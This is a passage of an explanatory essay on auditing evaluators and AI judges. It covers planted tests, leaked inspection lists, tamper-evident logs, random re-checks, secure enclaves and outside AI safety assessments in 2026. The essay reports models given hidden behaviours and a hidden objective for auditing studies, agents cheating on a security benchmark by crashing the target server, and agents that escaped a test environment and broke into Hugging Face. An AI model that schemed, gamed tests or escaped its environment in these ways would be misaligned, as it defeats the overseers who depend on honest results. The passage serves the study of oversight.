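Koehler (2011) argues in *Proficiency Tests to Estimate Error Rates in the Forensic Sciences* that the people who design and run the tests should have no connection to the laboratories they test and nothing to gain from the results. Houston's program falls short because the quality division reports to the same executives who run the rest of the center. The code company could insert disguised programs far more cheaply than a laboratory can fake a crime, but to meet Koehler's standard it would have to let an outsider write the programs and keep the list of which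 were tests.

### When the list gets out

People being tested have reason to find out in advance which cases will be checked. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees US auditors, inspects a selection of each large accounting firm's audits. KPMG had been doing badly in these inspections. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, people at the firm obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. Former board employees whom KPMG had hired, and one person still at the board, supplied the lists. KPMG staff then reviewed listed audits and revised the paperwork. In 2019 the commission fined the firm $50 million for this and for cheating on internal training exams.

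The inspected audits were real rather than planted, but the secrecy had the same purpose. A sample is evidence about the remaining audits only if the firm has treated them all alike. Suppose an inspector plans to check 50 of the code judge's 1,000 rulings, and the company learns which ones. It can correct the mistakes among them, of which it should expect about eight, and the inspector will see a perfect record while about 152 mistakes remain in the other 950.

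KPMG learned of the leak from an internal source, not from suspicious inspection results. An inspector can make a leaked list of cases less useful by choosing the cases only after the rulings are final. Gujarat's unannounced backchecks had this advantage because the auditor had already taken the readings when the college teams arrived.

### Assessors who know which treatment a patient had

Medical researchers have measured what happens when assessors know whose work they are judging. In a clinical trial, an assessor who knows which patients received the new treatment may be more likely to record them as improved when the evidence is unclear.

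Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, collected 21 trials in which both blinded and unblinded assessors rated the same outcome. They compared the two sets of ratings by odds ratio, which is the odds of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the odds without it. The unblinded assessors' odds ratios were on average 0.64 times those of the blinded assessors, which made the treatments look 36 percent more effective by this measure (95 percent interval, 4 to 57 percent).

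A few changed ratings can produce an exaggeration of this size. Suppose a trial has 100 treated and 100 untreated patients, and a blinded assessor finds that 50 of the treated patients and 60 of the untreated patients failed to improve. The odds ratio is (50/50) / (60/40), or 0.67. An unblinded assessor who moves five treated patients to "improved" and five untreated ones to "not improved" will get (45/55) / (65/35), or 0.44. That is a third lower, although the two assessors agree on 95 percent of the patients. Hróbjartsson and colleagues likewise found that a few misclassified patients accounted for the bias.

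The later MetaBLIND study appeared to contradict this. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard et al., 2020) compared trials that had blinding with similar trials that did not, using 142 meta-analyses covering 1,153 trials. It found no evidence of an average difference in treatment effects. For assessors rating subjective outcomes, it estimated that a lack of blinding exaggerated effects by about 14 percent, but the margin of error included zero.

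Both results can be correct. The 2012 comparison used two assessors within the same trial, so differences between patients or hospitals could not explain the gap. MetaBLIND compared separate trials, and the many other differences between them could hide a real effect of blinding. Some trials described as blinded may also not have been, for example because patients told the assessor which treatment they had received. But researchers who use two sets of assessors may do so because they expect bias, in which case the 2012 figure would be too high for trials in general. The two margins of error also overlap, so a modest average effect would fit both studies.

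The 2012 review is therefore better evidence that knowing the treatment can change an assessor's ratings, and MetaBLIND is better evidence that this does not reliably distort published trials by a large amount. The code company could measure how much the author's name matters in its own work without settling the general question. It could have one group of graders score 200 submissions with the author's name and a different group score the same submissions without it.

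### AI auditors and planted faults

AI developers have begun to test auditors of language models on cases with known answers. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some flatter users, some quietly favor Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some invent citations about AI safety. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship program.

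The auditor was an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), then submitted ten guesses about the hidden behavior. Another AI model decided whether any of the guesses was right. The researchers ran this test 16 times on each model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0 percent with the best additional tool. With that tool, a helper model wrote many different openings for a text, the model under audit continued them, and the agent received the results.

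The researchers fixed the right answers before the agent began, so they could not redefine a fault afterwards to fit a guess. They also tested every tool on the same models under the same limits. Both figures depended on choices the researchers controlled, so the difference between 35.5 and 58.0 percent is more informative than either figure alone.

The agent's success depended heavily on which fault was planted. With ordinary chat, it detected a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17 of 64. The same agent would have scored 94 percent on a benchmark containing only the first fault and 27 percent on one containing only the second. Success also depended on how the fault was planted. With the best tool, the agent succeeded about 85 percent of the time on models that had learned the behavior from documents describing it, but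 only about 31 percent on models that had learned it from examples.

An auditor that knew the list of 14 behaviors and picked its ten allowed guesses from it at random would be right 71 percent of the time without examining anything, which is better than the best tool's result. Nothing suggests that Haiku had the list, but Sheshadri and colleagues have since published it, and it may end up in the training data of future AI models.

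The model that compares the guesses with the right answer can also raise or lower the score. If it wrongly credited one in ten failed runs, a true success rate of 35.5 percent would be measured as 42 percent. In some runs, the agent had summaries describing how a model grew steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation, but it mistook this for sycophancy. The researchers treat this as a miss, though a more lenient matching model might count it as correct.

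Every model in the benchmark has a planted fault, and wrong guesses carry no penalty. The score therefore measures sensitivity but not how often the agent would report a fault in a sound model. The agent also has advance notice that there is a fault to find, as a laboratory does with an announced sample. If the agent finds a genuine fault that the original model already had, the scoring counts it as a wrong guess.

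The researchers developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models, and the overall results appear to include those 12. Even if the best tool had succeeded in every run on those 12, it would still have succeeded in about 47 percent of runs on the other 44, compared with at most 45 percent for ordinary chat. But 12 of the 44 have faults that the researchers had used in development, so a test with entirely new faults would be more convincing.

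In an earlier test, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, 2025) gave four teams of human auditors a model without telling them what was wrong with it. The model's hidden aim was to get high scores from the system that rated it in training, whether or not this helped users. Three teams discovered the aim. The fourth, which lacked the others' access to the model's internal workings and training data, did not.

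Three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19 to 99 percent, and all four teams studied the same fault, so the result can't show that people are better than AI agents at this work. People can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer, but an agent can, because it can start with no memory of its earlier attempts. More runs give a more precise result for the 14 faults in AuditBench, but they don't show how the agent would do on other faults.

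### What 50 planted faults can show

Suppose the code company plants 50 faulty programs and the judge rejects 30 of them. The judge's measured sensitivity is 60 percent, with a standard error of the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 50, or 6.9 percentage points. The 95 percent interval runs from about 46 to 74 percent. If the judge's true sensitivity were 60 percent and a rival's were 70, the rival would still have about a one in eight chance of scoring lower when each was tested on a separate set of 50 faulty programs. The company would need about 370 faulty programs to narrow the interval to five points either way. It would also need to include sound programs to measure specificity.

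Koehler notes that a forensic examiner who makes no mistakes in 100 tests could still have an error rate of about 3 percent. Because examiners have limited time, he recommends using such tests to estimate error rates across a profession rather than for each examiner. An AI judge can take thousands of tests, so its operator is more likely to run short of good test cases than of time.

More test cases don't help if they are the wrong kind. Suppose the judge catches 90 percent of obvious faults and 15 percent of subtle ones, and 60 percent of the faults in real submissions are obvious. Its true sensitivity is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15, or 60 percent. If the company's engineers plant nine obvious faults for every subtle one, they will measure 82.5 percent no matter how many they plant.

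Some tests for fingerprint examiners have been too easy. Mejia and colleagues cite research showing that the prints in one vendor's tests were of higher quality than those in real cases. Planted faults in AI models may also be too easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model to have one narrow fault can leave traces inside it that a more gradually acquired fault would not.

Koehler suggests drawing a random sample of real cases and making new test cases that resemble them, using an agreed scale to check that the new cases are as difficult as the real ones. The code company could do the same by basing its planted faults on bugs from past submissions. But it could only use bugs that somebody had found, which are probably easier to detect than the ones everyone missed.

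## Audit logs and random re-checks

Inspectors who pick their cases only after the rulings are final need some assurance that the operator can't change those rulings later. An *append-only log* provides this by letting the operator add entries while outsiders can detect any change or removal. The log protects a track record only if its entries contain enough information for an outsider to recompute the score.

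### What an entry must hold

| Part of the entry | What an outsider needs it for |
|---|---|
| Case number | Finding missing or duplicate cases |
| Version and settings of the judge | Running the same judge again |
| Prompt and rubric (the scoring guide) | Seeing whether the standard changed between cases |
| Full transcript | Seeing what the judge read and what it wrote |
| Ruling and time | Confirming that the ruling came before the answer |
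| Right answer, its date and who set it | Recomputing the score and spotting graders with a stake in it |
| Each correction, as a new entry | Computing the score with and without corrections |

The last row would have exposed the relabeling in the first section, where a grader changed 40 of the code judge's mistakes to correct rulings, raising its accuracy from 84 to 88 percent. If the old entries stay in place, an outsider can compute both figures and see that all 40 changes favored the judge.

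Logs of AI agents need more detail because agents act in several steps. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) lists five things needed to repeat an agent's run: the version of the environment, the task, the agent's configuration, the settings for generating text, and the random seed.

Transcripts take up the most space, but some faults are visible only there and not in a record of passes and fails. In November 2025, Hamin and Edelman of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, reported on a search of the center's stored transcripts for cheating. In at least 4.8 percent of the transcripts from one internal security benchmark, the agent succeeded by cheating, for example by crashing the target server instead of exploiting the intended weakness.

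*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes an agent's answer that two leading AI judges scored at 0.85 or higher out of 1. The record of the agent's actions showed that it had never retrieved the document its answer depended on. Flynt's scoring program, which compares such records with fixed rules, gave the answer zero. The program always gives the same record the same score, so an outsider can reproduce the score.

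### Committing to a ruling in advance

The code company can't publish its customers' programs, but it can publish their *hashes*. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, any change to the file gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

A hash also lets the company prove that it made a ruling before anyone knew the right answer. The company writes down the case number, the ruling and a long random number, and publishes the hash of all three, which cryptographers call a *commitment*. Once the answer is known, the company reveals all three, and anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that the ruling hasn't changed. The random number keeps the ruling secret until the company reveals it. Without it, a reader could hash "case 417, pass" and "case 417, fail" and see which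 one matched.

The company could still cheat by publishing two commitments for case 417, one to "pass" and one to "fail", and later opening only the correct one. The rules must therefore allow only one commitment per case number and count any commitment the company never opens as a mistake.

### How a hash tree works

The company can use a *hash tree* (or Merkle tree) to combine the 1,000 hashes into one instead of publishing each separately. Suppose the log has four entries, A, B, C and D.

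1. The company hashes each entry to get *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*.
2. It hashes *a* and *b* together to get *ab*, and *c* and *d* together to get *cd*.
3. It hashes *ab* and *cd* together to get the *root*, then signs and publishes the root with the time and the number of entries.

To prove that the log includes C, the company gives the reader C, *d* and *ab*. The reader hashes C to get *c*, combines it with *d* to get *cd*, combines that with *ab*, and checks that the result equals the published root. If the company had altered C, the result would not match.

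To check that an entry is in a log of four, the reader needs two hashes from the company. Each doubling of the log adds one more, so ten hashes are enough for a log of up to 1,024 entries. With the common SHA-256 method, ten hashes take up 320 bytes.

When the company adds a fifth entry, E, it hashes E to get *e* and combines the old root with *e* to make the new root. Readers who kept the old root can do the same calculation. If the result matches the new root, the first four entries are unchanged.

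The same method works for larger logs but takes more hashes. To show that a log of 2,000 entries extends an earlier one of 1,000, the company supplies nine hashes. Six cover the old entries, in blocks of 512, 256, 128, 64, 32 and 8, and three cover the new ones. The reader combines the six to get the old root and all nine to get the new root, without downloading or comparing the entries themselves.

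### Certificate Transparency

The web already relies on logs of this kind. A browser treats a site as a bank's real site because a company called a certificate authority has vouched for it in a digital certificate. In 2011 an authority improperly issued a certificate for Google's domains, and attackers used it against internet users in Iran.

Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs that makes such certificates easier to discover. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling write in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* that it is meant to let anyone audit the certificate authorities, notice suspect certificates, and audit the logs themselves.

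An authority could escape this scrutiny by not logging its bad certificates, as *How will Certificate Transparency Logs be Audited in Practice* (2018) points out. Browsers therefore require each certificate to come with a log operator's signed promise to add it to the log within a set period, usually 24 hours. According to the IETF's 2021 draft of *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, anyone who has seen such a promise can later demand proof that the log includes the certificate. If the operator can't provide it, that is evidence of a fault.

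Certificate Transparency logs have failed fairly often. Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. In six cases, an operator promised to add a certificate and never did. In four, an operator signed roots inconsistent with one another.

Ayer attributes only one of the 23 failures to a security compromise. Six, and probably four more, happened because the software signed promises first and added the certificates later. The code company could avoid this fault by adding each ruling to its log before giving the customer a receipt. The count covers only failures that outsiders noticed, so it doesn't rule out a successful forgery.

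In 2021 a single flipped bit, probably caused by faulty hardware or a cosmic ray, made a certificate log called Yeti 2022 unusable. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) reports that this did not affect people using the web. Certificates normally appear in more than one log, so losing one log does little harm. If the code company kept only one log, the same accident would break its record, and customers would have to decide whether to believe the company's explanation.

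### Wrong, missing and conflicting entries

A hash tree preserves false entries just as it preserves true ones. A software bug led two of Google's logs to accept three certificates they should have rejected (Hurst, 2016, *November 2015 Google ‘pilot’ and ‘aviator’ logged 3 certs with invalid signatures*). Similarly, if the code company's grader records the wrong answer for case 417, the tree will prove only that the entry is in the log and hasn't changed.

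Readers also can't tell whether the log includes every case. If the company made 1,000 rulings and entered only 920, the tree for those 920 would still pass every test. Another party, such as the website where customers store their code, could number the submissions before the judge sees them. The company would then have to explain any missing number. Customers could also refuse any ruling that comes without a receipt from the log, as browsers refuse unlogged certificates.

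Numbering is less useful if the company can run the judge privately first. It could try the judge on 2,000 programs, then submit for numbering only the 1,000 on which it expects a good score. This is harder to do with customers' programs, because customers expect a ruling on everything they send. But if the programs come from the company's own coding model, no outsider is expecting a ruling on each one.

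The company could also keep two logs, and show a customer the one in which the judge failed case 417 and an auditor the one in which the judge passed it. Each log would be consistent with its own earlier versions, so the customer and the auditor would discover the difference only by comparing roots.

An outside *witness* can make that comparison for them. The witness stores the latest root it has signed, and signs a new one only after checking that the new log extends the old. Readers then reject any root without the witness's signature. If two of three witnesses must sign each root, two conflicting roots would need four signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both. But witnesses don't check whether the rulings were right, and if the company runs all three, it can have them sign whatever it likes.

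### How many entries to re-check

Someone therefore has to compare some of the entries with what actually happened. To raise the judge's recorded accuracy from 84 to 89 percent, the company would have to falsify 50 of its 1,000 entries, or 5 percent. If a checker draws 20 entries at random and recognizes any false one among them, the chance of finding at least one is 64 percent (1 − 0.95^20). With 59 entries, the chance rises to 95 percent.

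In general, if *w* is the share of wrong entries and *n* the number of checks,

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − *w*)^*n*.

| Wrong entries | 20 checks | 59 checks | 300 checks | Checks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 95% | over 99.9% | 59 |
| 2% | 33% | 70% | 99.8% | 149 |
| 1% | 18% | 45% | 95% | 299 |

For a 95 percent chance of finding a false entry, the number of checks needed is roughly three divided by *w*. This number barely depends on the length of the log, so 59 checks work almost as well for 100,000 entries as for 1,000. But finding a false entry is much easier than estimating how many there are. A checker who found one false entry in 59 checks could say only that the true share of false entries was probably between 0.04 and 9 percent.

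These figures assume that the checker recognizes every false entry. If the checker notices only 60 percent of them, each check of a log with 5 percent false entries has a 3 percent chance of finding one, and the company's customers would need 99 checks instead of 59.

Honest records can also fail a re-check, because AI judges don't always give the same verdict on the same material. In Im's study of AI agents, GPT-4.1-mini gave the same verdict twice on 98.2 percent of conversations. If the code judge were equally consistent, 59 re-runs of an entirely honest log would produce at least one mismatch about two thirds of the time. The checker should therefore decide in advance how many mismatches are acceptable, or compare the entry with a stored transcript instead of running the judge again.

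### Who draws the sample

If the company draws the sample, it can keep drawing until it gets one without false entries. If 5 percent of the entries are false, a random sample of 20 has none 36 percent of the time, so the company would need about three attempts on average. A sample of 59 would take about 21 attempts, which a computer can make almost instantly.

To prevent this, the company should first publish the root and the number of entries. The checker can then choose the case numbers by applying a formula published beforehand to the result of a later public event that nobody controls, such as a lottery draw. Anyone can repeat the calculation. The company also shouldn't appoint the checker, for the same reasons it shouldn't appoint its own grader.

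The framework by Raza and colleagues calls for an independent evaluator to repeat 2 percent of submissions. A submission is an organization's whole evaluation of an AI system, not a single ruling. With 1,000 submissions, the evaluator would repeat 20. If the sample were random and 5 percent of submissions were false, the chance of catching at least one false submission would be the same 64 percent. With 100 submissions, the evaluator would repeat only two, and the chance would be about 10 percent. A fixed number of re-runs would protect a small program better than a fixed percentage.

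The sample is only partly random. The framework aims to include every submitting organization at least once per cycle, which 20 re-runs can't do if there are more than 20 organizations. Any remaining re-runs go mainly to submissions whose scores are close to a safety cutoff. This is sensible, since Gujarat's pollution auditors clustered their false readings just below the legal limit. But an operator who falsely reported an unsafe-action rate of 5 percent would attract less attention than one whose agent's rate really was just under the 20 percent cutoff.

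The evaluator flags a re-run only if it differs from the original by more than the reported margin of error. If the code company tested its judge on 100 cases and reported 89 percent, the range within that margin would be about 83 to 95 percent, so the evaluator would not flag a re-run that gave the true 84 percent. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that re-running a sample reduces but does not eliminate the conflict of interest in self-evaluation. Their rule assigns the re-runs to an independent evaluator but does not specify who draws the sample.

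### Secure hardware

A re-run is useful only if it uses the same model. When a model's weights are secret, its owner usually has to run it, and could substitute a better model for the test. Engineers have tried to prevent this with *secure enclaves*, protected areas of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip hashes the software it loads and signs the hashes with a key that depends on secrets built in at the factory. An outsider can check the signature to confirm which software is running, which is called *attestation*.

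Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, tested a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, in an enclave. The model's owner and the auditor load the model, test program and test cases into the enclave, which produces a signed statement linking the hashes of all three to the result. The statement then goes into a public log.

Their enclave could not use a graphics processor (GPU), so it was slow and expensive. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on the same kind of processor without an enclave and $0.12 on a GPU. The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's introduction gives this ratio as 21.7, which matches the processor without an enclave. The team also had to compress the model, which then scored 51.4 percent on a knowledge test, compared with 58.9 percent for the uncompressed version on a GPU.

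Newer hardware has removed most of that slowdown. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that a secure GPU runs an 8-billion-parameter model less than 7 percent slower, and that the slowdown is near zero for a model with 70 billion. Larger models need several GPUs, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that also encrypts the links between them.

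In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, this way. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) supplied secret prompts that no model had ever processed, and its staff graded the answers. Google didn't see the prompts, and AVERI didn't see the model's weights. The researchers, citing NVIDIA, put the slowdown at under 5 percent. They say legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing costs.

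An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer don't collude against them. In this pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner, and its services signed and verified the attestation report. Outsiders also could not inspect all of the code for running the model, because some of it was proprietary. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Trask and colleagues, half of whom list Google as an affiliation, disclose these weaknesses and plan to revisit them.

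Most customers can't yet ask for such evidence. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that none of the four AI vendors it examined offers secure GPU execution through its ordinary model service. Microsoft's Azure has a confidential service for running language models, though, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). The service's public policy names the approved versions of the model, the software and the system prompt. For an AI judge, the policy would also cover the grading instructions.

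### Cryptographic proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* is a mathematical certificate that a particular computation gave a particular result. Anyone can check it quickly, without seeing the secret inputs or having to trust a chip. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) showed how to use such proofs to certify that a model with secret weights achieved a stated score.

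Producing the proof is the slow part. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, cite zkLLM, a system that needs 803 seconds to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model processed 2,048 tokens of text. If the code judge were that size and read a submission of that length for each ruling, proving 1,000 one-word rulings would take over nine days on one GPU. Written explanations would take much longer. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate of 18 days for a single 2,000-token answer, although some newer systems save time by proving a whole answer at once.

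*Sable* (2026) reports proving times per parameter and token that are 40 to 64 times shorter than zkLLM's. At that rate, proving 1,000 rulings by a 32-billion-parameter judge would take roughly 9 to 14 hours. Part of the gain comes from a faster GPU, and Sable does not yet hide the model's weights.

The company Attestable claims to prove 53 tokens per second for a model of similar size. But the consultancy noze found in *Cryptographic proofs over inference* that Attestable had not named its proof system or released anything that would let outsiders repeat the test.

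Proving only random parts of a computation takes much less computation than proving all of it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that puts a model's intermediate results into a hash tree and opens some of them for inspection. For a 7-billion-parameter model, building the tree takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. However, readers have to accept an assumption about how distinguishable different models' internal results are, whereas a full proof relies on cryptography.

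*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) also proposes random checks, and accounts for a dishonest provider that retries until it gets a favorable sample. If half of the computation is false, the chance that 105 random checks all miss it is one in 2^105. Even with 2^64 attempts, the provider would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of passing.

Song's default settings tolerate false computation in just under half of an answer, so a provider could replace that share of its words without detection. The defaults are meant to catch a provider that secretly runs a cheaper model. They don't protect an AI judge's ruling, which may be a single word at the end of a long explanation. Stricter settings need more checks and would still let a provider change one word.

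Even a perfect proof would show only that a particular model produced particular outputs from particular inputs. The code company could still choose easy cases, supply wrong answers, or run 20 attested tests and publish the best. In the procedure Trask and colleagues describe, the parties can agree that only one of them will receive the result, and whoever hosts the enclave can switch it off. To stop the company from hiding 19 of the 20 tests, an outsider would have to record each test before it began and count any without a published result as a failure.

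## Who grades AI evaluators in 2026

An evaluator's independence depends on who picks it, who pays it, who can withhold its findings and who checks its past rulings. In 2026, the company that built the AI model often has a say in the first three, but it is less clear who checks the past rulings.

### In-house ratings

AI companies do much of their evaluation themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index to track how much of the company's research AI has taken over. Anthropic is the operator, and its models do the rating, which makes them both evaluator and subject.

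An index like this can rise just because the rater changed. Suppose AI leads 10 percent of research tasks in both March and September, and the rating model always labels those tasks correctly. If the March model also mislabels 5 percent of the human-led tasks as AI-led, the index will be 14.5 percent. If a newer model mislabels 15 percent of them in September, the index will be 23.5 percent, a rise of nine points with no change in the work. Having both models rate the same earlier tasks would reveal the difference. People who had not seen the models' ratings could then rate a sample to show how far off each model was.

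Companies also publish some of their test results in *system cards*, the reports that often accompany a new model. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), these reports can contain little detail about how companies reached their results.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such gaps are. Its public tool combines about 102,000 test results for 5,816 models and labels each as reported by the model's developer, an outsider, or the two together. For 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers had nothing to compare it with.

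When several organizations reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5 percent threshold in 51.9 percent of cases. Different test settings may explain some of these differences, but readers often can't check them. In 96.5 percent of cases, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. When a developer and an outsider both reported a result, the outsiders filled in 16.6 percent of these settings and the developers filled in none.

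Readers can see from the labels which scores come from an interested party, but not which scores are right, since a developer can report an accurate score and an outsider can make a mistake.

### Evaluators who want to be invited back

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence for them. Outside evaluators usually work on terms the company has agreed to, which affect what they can find and publish.

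METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before publication. METR (2026) disclosed this at the top of the post, so readers know that OpenAI could have influenced the text, but not whether it did.

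Evaluators also often have little time. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed on five business days to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model before its release and got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work, which a customer who learned only that it had tested Astra would not know.

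An evaluator that refuses a company's money can still depend on it in other ways. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC (2026). It says it takes no payment from AI companies, except that they let it use their products without charging it for all the computing power. But METR has acknowledged that this free use, and its work with unreleased models, give it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

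Evaluators have also told Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, that they have to be careful because they want the companies to let them back in, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. An evaluator that depends on repeat access to a company is in much the same position as the Gujarat auditors who depended on repeat business, even if the company pays it no fee.

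### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts software for AI developers. OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a third researcher to examine what had happened. METR took no payment for this review.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the team initially had two days on site and returned twice, for six days in total. There was so much material that the team delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which the team said had significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers. One team member, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

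To their credit, the reviewers acknowledged that they relied on AI evaluators whose rulings they lacked the time to check in full. The review therefore can't establish how much the agents overlooked. To estimate that, someone would have to read a random sample of the records the agents had reported as unremarkable.

*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, another organization that evaluates AI models, also uses the Hugging Face incident to argue for earlier access. Apollo points out that outsiders have usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. The incident happened much earlier in development, so even a perfect test of the finished model would have come too late. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

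### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had pledged to embed independent evaluators in his own company.

Anthropic began with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. The embedded staff were to test safeguards and assess whether models behave in line with human values. Anthropic picked the evaluator and pays it directly, citing the urgency of the work. It said that no settled system for funding independent evaluation existed and that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources, CNBC reports. Accenture has a separate deal with Anthropic to promote business use of its AI tools. The companies' press releases did not address this possible conflict of interest, according to NPR.

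OpenAI published four areas it wanted outside assessors to test and seven principles for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one condition was that the company should have time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This delay protects users from anyone who would exploit the problems. But once OpenAI has changed the model, nobody can confirm the original finding unless the company keeps the old version and lets someone test it.

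### Three dismissals

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. They say OpenAI punished them for speaking openly about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI says they broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

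Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. He denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Korbak says the reason OpenAI gave him was how he had communicated with METR. Talking to METR was part of his job, and OpenAI did not tell him what he had done wrong, according to his account in The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»*, which relays an Associated Press report.

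OpenAI denies that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, reports that the company also says the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organization. OpenAI has not publicly described the misconduct in detail, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

Either way, the dismissals may affect outside evaluation. Employees know which tests went badly and which records are worth reading, and an evaluator with only a few weeks needs such tips. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak and worry that the company will search their phones for messages to outsiders. If he is right, evaluators will hear less, even from employees who could have talked without breaking any rule.

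### OpenAI's November pilots

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it examines | One limit on its work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developer's controls, and whether anyone could detect it | OpenAI selects the employees it can speak to |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
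| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It can't publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will in effect grade OpenAI as an evaluator, under terms set out in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs, approves the staff and decides on requests for more access.

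Transluce has editorial control over its report. OpenAI can see the report before publication and ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. If the removals significantly affect the conclusions, Transluce can say so. It will also publish what access it requested, which requests OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its findings. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete version.

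The ban on publishing results from internal models could make OpenAI's tests look better than they are. Suppose the tests catch 90 percent of serious faults in released models but only 50 percent in internal ones. Transluce could publish only the first figure, even though the Hugging Face incident shows that a model can do harm before release.

Transluce will also review a large number of transcripts from earlier training and test runs. Its published terms do not specify who chooses them. If OpenAI chooses them, finding no missed faults in them will be only weak evidence that the other transcripts have none.

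Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavorable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can propose employees to interview. The team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone who contacts it and is not on the approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

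Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This keeps rumors out of the report but gives OpenAI some control over evidence that exists only in employees' memories. Under the terms quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain its working conditions an essential part of the pilot.

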